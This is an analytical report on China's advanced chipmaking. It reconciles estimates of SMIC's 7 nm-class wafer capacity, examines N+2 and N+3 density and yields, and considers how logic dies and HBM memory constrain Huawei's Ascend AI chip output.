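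| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | SMIC, wafers for AI chips only | 7,000 in 2025; 18,000 by 2027 |
| UBS | early 2026 | China, "advanced" factories, possibly 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 150,000–160,000 targeted by end-2027 |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | China, output at 7 nm and 5 nm performance levels | under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years |

### Why SemiAnalysis and Nikkei disagree

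Different definitions explain the Morgan Stanley figure and perhaps the UBS one. They explain much less of the gap between SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 wafers and Nikkei's of fewer than 20,000. Both figures are for roughly the same class of chip, and Nikkei's should be larger because it covers the whole country.

Part of the gap could arise because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, while Nikkei reported output. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so output lags behind capacity when capacity is growing. If SMIC's capacity had risen steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month during 2025, it would have grown by about 2,000 each month, and the lag would explain about 6,000 of the gap of 25,000 or more.

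The rest would have to be idle capacity. A factory that can start 45,000 wafers but delivers fewer than 20,000 is running at less than 45 per cent of capacity, yet SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Demand for its advanced lines was also strong. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, considered SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design skill. With customers waiting, it would be odd for SMIC to leave half of its most advanced capacity unused.

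An estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity based on purchased machines could easily be higher than one based on finished wafers, because some of the machines may not yet be part of a complete production line. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the machines might not form production lines that year, Tom's Hardware reported. He did not say which tools were missing or which process they were for.

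A rough estimate of demand also supports the lower figure. According to CSIS's 2023 paper, analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC's 7 nm processors, and a wafer holds about 550 such chips. If 50 to 70 per cent of the chips work, as CSIS's sources said in 2025, the phones would require 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month. Adding Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 for AI chips brings the total to between 20,000 and 25,000. This excludes processors for laptops, servers and telecoms equipment, and the phone sales figure was a forecast, but it is hard to find uses for another 20,000 wafers a month in 2025.

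SMIC's plans also fit a low starting point better. RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC intended to double its 7 nm output in 2026. Doubling 20,000 gives 40,000, while doubling 45,000 gives 90,000, which is more than SemiAnalysis forecast even for 2027.

### Hua Hong and the factories linked to Huawei

SMIC may soon not be the only Chinese company with a 7 nm-class line. Sources told Reuters that the contract-chipmaking arm of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, could produce such chips and would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). Huawei reportedly helped, and the AI chip designer Biren plans to use the line. Even 5,000 wafers a month would be a small addition, but Hua Hong doesn't have to develop the process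 from scratch. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

This kind of sharing weakens controls that apply only to SMIC, but not the Dutch and Japanese rules, which apply to all of China. However, Hua Hong can use older ASML scanners already in China.

The factories linked to Huawei could matter more, but there is less evidence about them. The Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, and that together they could exceed SMIC's comparable capacity. It could not establish who would own them, and Huawei denied planning factories of its own. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs them, and estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would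 make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Nikkei named two companies in southern China: PengXinWei, which develops chips and runs pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, which is aiming for chips denser than 10 nm. None of these sources reports how many wafers the plants have made.

Adding these factories to SMIC's total could also count the same machines twice. CSIS's sources said in 2025 that two lesser-known chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment by promising to use it for older chips, then had too few customers to use it fully. In late 2024, SMIC negotiated to take over machines from both companies and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. SMIC needed these tools to expand, and by early 2025 they were at SN2, either running or waiting for installation. Equipment that looked like separate capacity in 2024 may therefore have become part of SMIC's capacity a few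 months later.

### What is inside N+2 and N+3

The wafer counts depend on sources, but the chips can be examined directly with an electron microscope. SMIC's first 7 nm-class products, in 2021 or 2022, were simple chips for mining cryptocurrency. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with the Kirin 9000S, a far more complex processor that SMIC made with its N+2 process. After the first teardowns, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) called N+2 "a true 7nm process" in terms of density. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is reportedly a close copy of N7, the first 7 nm process from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

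SMIC's next process appeared in late 2025 in another phone chip, the Kirin 9030. The reverse-engineering firm TechInsights identified the process as N+3 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Ahmad and Wagner then measured cross-sections of a Kirin 9030 and of a cheap phone processor that TSMC had made on N6, an improved version of N7. N+3 was slightly denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million for N6. They calculated these theoretical densities from the size of two common building blocks of logic, and a whole chip never reaches them. From N+2 to N+3, the height of the standard cell shrank from 252 to 228 nm, and the distance between transistor gates from about 63 to 57 nm. Those two changes alone fit about 22 per cent more logic on each wafer. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s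 Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw less progress in the transistors, with little improvement in the spacing of fins or gates.

The extra density requires more patterning. The finest wires in N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with about 40 nm in N+2 and N6. With one round of the side-wall method, an immersion scanner can make wires that repeat every 36 nm at best, so SMIC has to halve the pattern twice. One round is enough for the finest wires on N6. The transistor fins in N+3 probably start as ridges 128 nm apart, which two rounds turn into fins 32 nm apart.

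Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, expects Huawei to also use N+3 for the logic dies of its Ascend 950 and 960 AI chips.

### A density gap that EUV would narrow

N3P, the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors in a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's N+3 fits half as many, so 45,000 N+3 wafers carry about as many transistors as 23,000 N3P wafers, before accounting for any difference in yield.

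Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold lead in transistor density to last until at least 2030, since TSMC plans two denser generations by 2029. SMIC can still improve without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner describe two theoretical processes: N+4, with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, and N+5, with 163.6 million, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. N+4 would require one more layer of wiring, or perhaps two, to go through two rounds of halving. Even N+5 would reach less than three quarters of the density that TSMC already offers with N3P.

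The lack of EUV has made each further increase in density harder for SMIC without setting a fixed limit, while TSMC keeps advancing with better machines. N+3 is the first SMIC process for which the teardown evidence shows this clearly, because TSMC's N6 reaches almost the same density with simpler patterning.

A denser process usually brings other gains too, such as lower power use. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work on one watt. Part of the difference comes from Huawei's core design, but the processes that Apple uses also need less power at a given speed.

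### What the extra steps cost

Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated in 2023 that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 per cent. Lithography accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the cost of a 5 nm wafer, so the wafer would cost about 17 or 18 per cent more, which they rounded to 20. They expected subsidies to cover this easily. But their estimate leaves out the loss of yield, which they said was "likely" but did not quantify. If the share of working dies fell from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, the cost of each good die would rise by another third. A teardown cannot establish the yield, because it examines only chips that worked.

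The lack of EUV can't fully explain SMIC's slower progress on the older N+2, its 7 nm process. TSMC didn't use EUV for its first 7 nm process either, yet CSIS's 2023 paper gives that process's yield in 2017 as 76 per cent, against about 50 per cent for SMIC in 2023. TSMC also expanded production to more than 100,000 wafers a month using ASML's NXT:1980i, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie. Chinese factories could buy the same model without a Dutch licence until September 2024. CSIS's sources blamed SMIC's slower progress on a shortage of American inspection and measuring tools, which engineers need to find out why dies fail. Low volume also slowed progress, because engineers learn by running wafers.

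Yields on Huawei's much larger Ascend dies are lower still and need separate treatment.

### How many wafers can one scanner support?

The number of wafers that one immersion scanner supports is:

$$\text{wafers per month} = \frac{\text{wafers per hour} \times \text{hours} \times \text{utilisation}}{\text{immersion exposures per wafer}}$$

A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour and runs for 70 per cent of the 720 hours in a month would make 138,600 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 35 exposures, that is enough for about 4,000 wafers. A factory with twelve such scanners could start more than 45,000 wafers a month.

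Patel, Ahmad and Xie used more cautious inputs for SMIC. ASML claims 330 exposures an hour for the newest version of the NXT:1980, but they halved this to 165 because SMIC has older versions and probably exposes each layer to more light than ASML assumes. They counted 60 layers, although only about 40 are critical and older machines could do some of the rest. They had heard that SMIC would install 15 scanners in its first 7 nm factory, and concluded that these could support 30,000 wafers a month. That figure requires each scanner to run every hour of the month. At 70 per cent utilisation, the same scanners would support about 21,000.

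SMIC's company-wide utilisation rate of 93.7 per cent measures how much of its stated capacity it used. It can't replace the missing figure for scanner utilisation, because scanners also lose time to maintenance, calibration and waiting for wafers from other tools, and stated capacity already allows for some of that lost time. The 70 per cent utilisation used in most of the following cases is an assumption.

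| Case | Exposures per hour | Utilisation | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per scanner per month | Scanners for 45,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 275 | 70% | 35 | 3,960 | 12 |
| SemiAnalysis' 2023 inputs, no downtime | 165 | 100% | 60 | 1,980 | 23 |
| Same, with downtime | 165 | 70% | 60 | 1,386 | 33 |
| Critical layers only | 165 | 70% | 40 | 2,079 | 22 |
| Critical layers only, at ASML's claimed speed | 330 | 70% | 40 | 4,158 | 11 |
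| A denser process with more exposures | 165 | 70% | 80 | 1,040 | 44 |

The result varies by a factor of four and depends most on speed and the number of exposures. Nobody outside SMIC has published the number of immersion exposures for N+3, so the 80 in the last row is only an example, but it shows how a denser process can use up scanner time. N+3 puts 22 per cent more logic on a wafer than N+2, so if N+2 takes 60 exposures, N+3 must take fewer than 73 to produce more transistors per scanner.

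The number of immersion scanners doesn't limit SMIC's present capacity, even in the most pessimistic case. Chinese buyers received about 167 of them between 2022 and 2024, going by sales data ASML gave the House Select Committee. Making 45,000 wafers a month would take between 11 and 44 scanners, and SMIC already had "well over 30" in 2023, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie. Many of the 167 went to memory makers and factories for older chips, but SMIC is ASML's largest customer in China.

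CSIS's industry sources came to the same conclusion. In December 2024 they said SMIC had enough ASML immersion scanners for 85,000 FinFET wafers a month across SN1 and SN2, mostly because it had stocked up before the Dutch rules of 2023. That number would be lower if all the wafers were at 7 nm, since a 14 nm wafer needs fewer exposures, but 85,000 is still far above the 20,000 wafers a month that SMIC was making at 7 nm at the time. The sources said SMIC lacked American equipment for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. After it obtained some from SiEn, Pensun and Huawei, the next limit was the size of the SN2 building.

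The Dutch licensing requirement for immersion scanners therefore probably did little to limit SMIC's output up to the end of 2024, but it could limit output more as China expands. At SemiAnalysis' scanner speed, with 70 per cent utilisation and 40 to 60 exposures per wafer, making 100,000 wafers a month would take 49 to 73 scanners. China could do that if enough of its existing scanners go to advanced lines. Making another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 would take 240 to 360 more scanners, or three to four years of purchases at 2024's record rate. Each would need a Dutch licence unless Chinese manufacturers can supply it.

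### What people expected in 2022 and 2023

According to CSIS's 2023 paper, the American government hoped its October 2022 rules would push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice as well as new machines. This partly worked on the memory maker YMTC, which gave up its most advanced product, at least for a time. But SMIC kept advancing. It launched N+2 in a phone within a year of the rules and N+3 about two years after that, and its 7 nm capacity grew from roughly 12,000 wafers a month in late 2023 to 20,000 in early 2025.

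CSIS argues that the rules came too late. SMIC had been working on N+2 since early 2020 and already had most of the machines it needed, because a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its 14 nm equipment for 7 nm. SMIC could also buy Dutch and Japanese tools almost freely until the summer of 2023.

The opposite prediction has not held up well either. In September 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote that the controls were "not limiting China's manufacturing capabilities or capacity". They thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month in a factory that would have all its scanners by mid-2024 and need a few more quarters to ramp up. CSIS's figure for early 2025 is a third lower. Patel, Ahmad and Xie also expected Huawei and SMIC to produce a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, on a process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process arrived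 on time but has a density of 113 million. The first Ascend chip on the denser N+4 process is likely to be the 970, which Huawei plans for late 2028.

SemiAnalysis has changed its assessment. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues described SMIC as "hampered by export controls" in its early attempts to make Ascend dies, but they thought it would soon have enough capacity for Huawei and that memory had become the tighter limit. The queue of 15 chipmakers that Liang and Li describe suggests that logic capacity was still scarce for at least some designers in mid-2026. Huawei could have enough capacity while other designers wait, because it has more influence over SMIC than any other customer and can get its wafers first.

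Defenders of the controls now argue that SMIC has stagnated. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, described SMIC as "stuck at 7nm" because of American and allied equipment controls. N+3 is still in the 7 nm class, but it fits 22 per cent more logic on each wafer, which is a real improvement, though small by TSMC's standards. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, SMIC was four years behind the leading chipmakers in 2023 and is six years behind with N+3.

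## How many of Huawei's Ascend dies work, and who made them?

Only about a fifth of the large Ascend dies that SMIC makes on its N+2 process probably work at full performance. Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained dies from TSMC in Taiwan instead of SMIC.

### The dies from Taiwan

American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei later ordered dies through shell companies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million logic dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, also gives a figure of over two million, though it may come from the same officials. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million.

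The value of Huawei's order gives a rough check on these die counts. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024. Assuming a price of around $10,000 a wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. Half of those dies would have to work to give 2 million, and nearly three quarters to give 2.9 million. In 2020 about 41.5 per cent of Nvidia's dies from TSMC's 7 nm process had no defects, but those dies were larger than Huawei's and so more likely to contain one. It is therefore plausible that half of Huawei's dies work, but three quarters looks high unless Huawei bought more wafers or the 2.9 million includes flawed dies.

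TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B dies, and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since halted production and shipments, Notebookcheck reported. The finding corrected the common belief, found for example in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, that SMIC had made the 910B die. But a few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies.

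The Dutch and Japanese controls did not affect this supply, because they restrict machines sent to China and the machines that made these dies were in Taiwan. The United States tried to stop it in January 2025 with a rule that in effect limits orders for advanced chips at foundries such as TSMC to approved chip designers.

Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 are a poor measure of how many dies SMIC could make. Patel and colleagues estimated shipments of 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging. The dies from TSMC could have covered most or all of that. Patel and colleagues say Huawei used dies from both companies and would have produced far fewer chips without TSMC's.

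Shipments could also understate SMIC's output. Morgan Stanley estimated 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025. If all of them carried 910Bs, with 16 good dies per wafer, that would be about 1.3 million good dies for the year. Huawei did not have enough memory to use that many along with the TSMC dies, so some of SMIC's dies may have gone into storage.

Huawei's shipments in 2026 should provide more evidence about SMIC's production as the stock of TSMC dies runs out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use it up in 2026.

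### Twenty per cent or forty?

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so every figure comes from unnamed sources. They also count different things.

CSIS's March 2025 figure of 20 per cent is for bare 910B dies. About 80 fit on a wafer, and a source told CSIS that roughly 16 of them work at full performance, including some with harmless defects. The figure leaves out an unknown number that work at reduced performance, which CSIS says few of Huawei's customers want.

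A few weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported a yield of nearly 40 per cent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 per cent a year before. The newspaper defined yield as the percentage of functional chips made on the line, in a passage quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA H100*. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent, according to TrendForce's summary. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time.

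CSIS's industry sources said the 40 per cent figure was wrong. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's two sources may have also counted the lower-grade dies, which could also be called "functional". The figure may also include dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC, because at least some 910Cs contain them.

Packaging losses can't explain the gap between the 40 per cent yield and CSIS's figure. CSIS reports that roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survive packaging, which joins two logic dies to the memory. If the 40 per cent covered both die fabrication and packaging, about 53 per cent of the bare dies would have to work, which is even further from CSIS's figure. The 75 per cent also doesn't measure the quality of SMIC's wafers, since packaging can damage a die from either foundry.

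The most recent yield figure is for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC's N+2 process. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20 per cent for Cambricon's largest dies. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* applies that figure to two products, the Siyuan 590 and 690. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, the failures include dies that miss their speed or voltage targets, and Cambricon might be able to sell some of those as lesser products. The 690 was also very new, and TrendForce cites a rumour that its mass production had slipped from late 2025 to the second half of 2026, so its yield may reflect early trial runs.

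| Yield | Reported by | Product | What counts as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | Ascend 910C | "Functional" chips, possibly including lower grades |
| about 20% | CSIS, March 2025 | Ascend 910B die from SMIC | Bare dies at full performance |
| about 75% | CSIS, March 2025 | Ascend 910C | Chips that survive packaging |
| 50–70% | CSIS, March 2025 | Huawei phone processor from SMIC | Not specified |
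| about 20% | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Cambricon Siyuan 590 and 690 | Chips that meet their targets; lower grades apparently excluded |

### Why large dies fail more often

The simplest model of yield treats defects as specks that land on the wafer at random. If there are *D* defects per square centimetre on average, a die with an area of *A* square centimetres will have *A* × *D* of them on average. The probability that it has none is:

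$$Y = e^{-A \times D}$$

At 0.25 defects per square centimetre, dies of 665 mm² have about 1.7 defects on average, and 19 per cent have none. Dies of 400 mm² have one defect on average, and 37 per cent have none.

The formula works well for TSMC's 7 nm process. Nvidia's die measured 826 mm², so a yield of 41.5 per cent implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At that density, about 91 per cent of Apple's 83 mm² A12 phone processors should work, and CSIS reports a yield above 90 per cent for that chip.

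Under the formula, CSIS's yield estimate of 20 per cent fits SMIC's reported phone-chip yields better than the Financial Times' 40 per cent does. A yield of 20 per cent on the 910B die implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 72 per cent of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processors, which measure 137 mm², should work, just above the 50 to 70 per cent that CSIS heard for SMIC's phone chips. A yield of 40 per cent would imply 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and 83 per cent of the phone chips should work. CSIS is the source of both the phone yield and the 20 per cent, so the match isn't independent proof. Epoch AI instead starts by assuming that 70 per cent of Kirins work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre and a yield of only 12 per cent on an 800 mm² die.

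Many 910B dies fail simply because they are large. At the defect density TSMC had reached for Nvidia, 49 per cent of them would work, or 39 of the 80 on a wafer. SMIC gets about 16 working dies per wafer. Huawei's target of 60 per cent would require a density of 0.08 defects per square centimetre, lower than TSMC's in 2020, unless the target includes lower-grade dies.

Manufacturers can get more usable dies than the formula predicts, for two reasons. Defects tend to cluster, so the same number ruins fewer dies. A designer can also switch off the damaged part of a die. The 910B die appears to have 25 AI cores, according to Tom's Hardware, so a die with one faulty core may still be usable at lower performance.

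### From the 910C to the 950

Huawei has made its dies much smaller. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

The smaller die helps twice, because more of them fit on a wafer and a larger share of them work. The following figures are illustrations. They assume that every defect ruins a die, and they exclude packaging losses:

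| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die sites per wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Good dies per wafer at 0.25 defects per cm² | 15 | 53 |
| Wafers per month for one million chips a year | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| Good dies per wafer at 0.5 defects per cm² | 3 | 19 |
| Wafers per month for one million chips a year | 58,000 | 8,600 |

If a quarter of the 950s failed in packaging, as CSIS reported for the 910C, making one million would take about 4,200 wafers a month at the lower defect density and 11,500 at the higher one. Even the higher figure is little more than half of the 20,000 wafers a month that SMIC could start at 7 nm in early 2025. At the higher defect density, making one million 910Cs would take more wafers than any published estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2025.

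Part of the saving comes from putting less logic in each chip. The 950's two dies have 40 per cent less area than the 910C's, and the denser N+3 process makes up for only some of that loss. Huawei also seems to have moved the input and output circuits onto separate dies, judging by a purported picture of one version of the 950 that Epoch AI describes. The table leaves out the wafers needed for those dies.

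Nobody has published a yield for Ascend dies on N+3. In the pessimistic case of 0.5 defects per square centimetre, half of Huawei's 140 mm² Kirin 9030 phone chips would work, which isn't extreme for a new process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted low yields on large dies and concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. But two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging would make reasonable yields and large volumes possible. The arithmetic supports the second view for 400 mm² dies, provided that N+3's defect density isn't much higher than N+2's.

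Low yields could return with later chips. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to perform four times as well as the 950, but Epoch AI expects the move to N+4 to increase transistor density by only 20 per cent. Huawei would have to get most of the improvement from larger dies, which fail more often, or from putting more dies in each package, which makes it more likely that a chip is ruined during packaging.

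### Missing tools or an immature process?

The CSIS yields imply that SMIC's N+2 wafers have more than twice as many defects as TSMC's 7 nm wafers had in 2020. Patel and colleagues blame SMIC's poor yields on immaturity, export controls and the size of the Ascend die, but don't say how much each contributes. The comparison with TSMC already allows for die size, so of these causes, only immaturity and export controls could explain the difference.

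SMIC's lower yield isn't due to a lack of EUV, because TSMC also made Nvidia's 2020 chip without it. The process isn't new, either. CSIS dates SMIC's first 7 nm production to July 2021, more than three and a half years before CSIS reported the 20 per cent yield. TSMC reached 41.5 per cent on a larger die after only about two years of making 7 nm chips in volume.

SMIC has run far fewer wafers, though, and low yields on Ascend dies discourage it from making more of them. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

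The shortage of inspection tools slows learning further. An engineer who inspects wafers after each critical layer can catch a fault within days. If the fault shows up only when the finished wafer is tested, the factory may have run three months of production through the same step. A shortage of tools can therefore keep a process immature for years, so the two explanations overlap.

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate them:

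- **The same die before and after new tools arrived.** In early 2025 SMIC received inspection and measuring equipment from other Chinese factories. If the shortage was the main problem, the yield of the 910B die should have risen within a few quarters. Bloomberg's 20 per cent for Cambricon suggests there was no great improvement by December, but it is for different dies, at least one of them new.
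- **Small and large dies on the same process.** Random defects hurt large dies most, while a misaligned layer can ruin dies of any size. If 60 per cent of SMIC's phone chips work and 20 per cent of its 910B dies, the numbers fit a process that loses about 20 per cent of all dies regardless of size and has 0.21 random defects per square centimetre. But with a phone yield of 70 per cent the first kind of loss almost disappears, and with 50 per cent it rises to 37 per cent. CSIS's range is too wide to settle the matter.
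- **Where the bad dies are on the wafer.** Overlay errors tend to follow a pattern that repeats from wafer to wafer, whereas stray particles land anywhere. SMIC must have these maps, but outsiders don't.
- **A second factory.** Hua Hong has licensed N+2 and N+3 from SMIC. If it gets clearly better yields from the same process with different tools, SMIC's equipment is a more likely culprit than the process.

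The most likely explanation for SMIC's yield on N+2 is slow learning with too few inspection tools. The lack of EUV should matter more on N+3, where SMIC has to halve the spacing of the finest wires twice. Ahmad and Wagner found that the trenches for those wires narrow towards the bottom more than the trenches in the layers above. N+3's transistor fins are also taller relative to their width than N6's, which makes them more fragile. *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a TechInsights analyst expects "significant yield challenges", mainly because SMIC makes such closely spaced wires with DUV multi-patterning.

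Small losses add up over so many steps. If twenty extra steps each ruined 1 per cent of the dies, the total loss would be 18 per cent. More practice could reduce the loss at each step, but SMIC can't remove the steps without EUV. If N+3 still yields much less than N+2 on dies of the same size once SMIC has run as many wafers on N+3 as it had on N+2, the extra patterning will be the most likely reason.

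## What limits the number of finished Ascend chips?

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2025 and still limits output of the most capable ones. But about half of the Ascends that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 probably contain no HBM, and the supply of logic dies from SMIC may well limit output of those.

### How many Ascends does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the lowest estimate, telling a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 300,000 of its 910C chips in 2025 and 600,000 in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip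 as Nvidia wavers in China*. Patel and colleagues put the 2025 total for all Ascend models at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, the same number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

| Year | Estimate | Made by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues | Finished chips shipped, mostly 910Bs |
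| 2025 | at most 200,000 | US Commerce Department | Chips Huawei could make |
| 2025 | about 300,000 | Bloomberg's sources | Finished 910Cs only |
| 2025 | up to 1 million | Bloomberg's sources | Logic dies, including inventory |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | Finished chips shipped, including 653,000 910Cs |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI | Finished chips produced |
| 2026 | about 600,000 | Bloomberg's sources | Finished 910Cs only (plan) |
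| 2026 | up to 1.6 million | Bloomberg's sources | Logic dies, including inventory (plan) |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | Finished chips produced |

In the last two rows, Bloomberg counts dies and Epoch AI counts chips. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make 700,000 chips: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each, and 100,000 of a planned successor with four. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips contain 3 million logic dies, two in each.

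Most of that gap comes from the Ascend 950PR, the cheaper of two versions of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of them, but Bloomberg's sources described a plan with only two types of chip, which seems to leave the 950PR out. Without it, the chips Epoch AI expects contain 1.5 million dies, close to the plan, although Epoch AI expects fewer 910Cs than Huawei had intended to make.

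The 2025 figures are harder to reconcile. Patel and colleagues counted more than twice as many 910Cs as Bloomberg's sources. The estimates of total chips are closer, because the 300,000 910Cs reported by Bloomberg's sources would use 600,000 dies and leave up to 400,000 for the single-die 910B, making as many as 700,000 chips in all. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 does little to resolve the difference, since its model starts from the same number of stockpiled memory stacks that Patel and colleagues use.

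Kessler's figure is too low to be the number of chips Huawei shipped, unless all the other estimates are badly wrong. But he was talking about what Huawei could make, and he may have left out the dies it had obtained from TSMC. His figure also matches the 200,000 910Cs that Huawei offered to outside customers in 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources. They said Huawei reserved another 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects.

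### The memory stockpile

Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until the end of 2024, Huawei's supply came from South Korea, mostly from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on HBM exports to China and required full compliance from 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of them in that month. Other suppliers brought the stockpile to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if none fail in packaging.

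Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that this stockpile had come to limit Huawei's output. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and nearly 500,000 910Bs, but thought Huawei would lack the memory to finish many of these chips. They predicted that foreign HBM would run short by the end of 2025 and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would then supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

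Their estimate of logic supply is generous, since it implies about 2.5 million good dies from SMIC in 2025. At CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, that would take 13,000 wafers a month, nearly double the 7,000 that Zafar reports from Morgan Stanley. Their conclusion for 2025 still holds with the lower figure. At 7,000 wafers a month, SMIC would produce 1.3 million good dies. Together with the 2 million or more from TSMC, that exceeds what Huawei needed for all the Ascends it shipped in 2024 and 2025.

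Patel and colleagues also point out that China asked American negotiators to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This is weaker evidence, because a government may ask for whatever it thinks it can get.

### Epoch AI's model of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory available from each source:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Basis of the estimate |
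|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably not HBM | Press report of Huawei's plan |
| 910C | 430,000 | HBM from the 2024 stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | Stacks left over from earlier production |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | Forecasts of wafers used for HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors |

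The stockpile calculation assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei would have used 7.6 million of them to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging and their memory was lost. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs after the same losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it assumes that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. In its model, Huawei uses up the rest of the stockpile in 2026.

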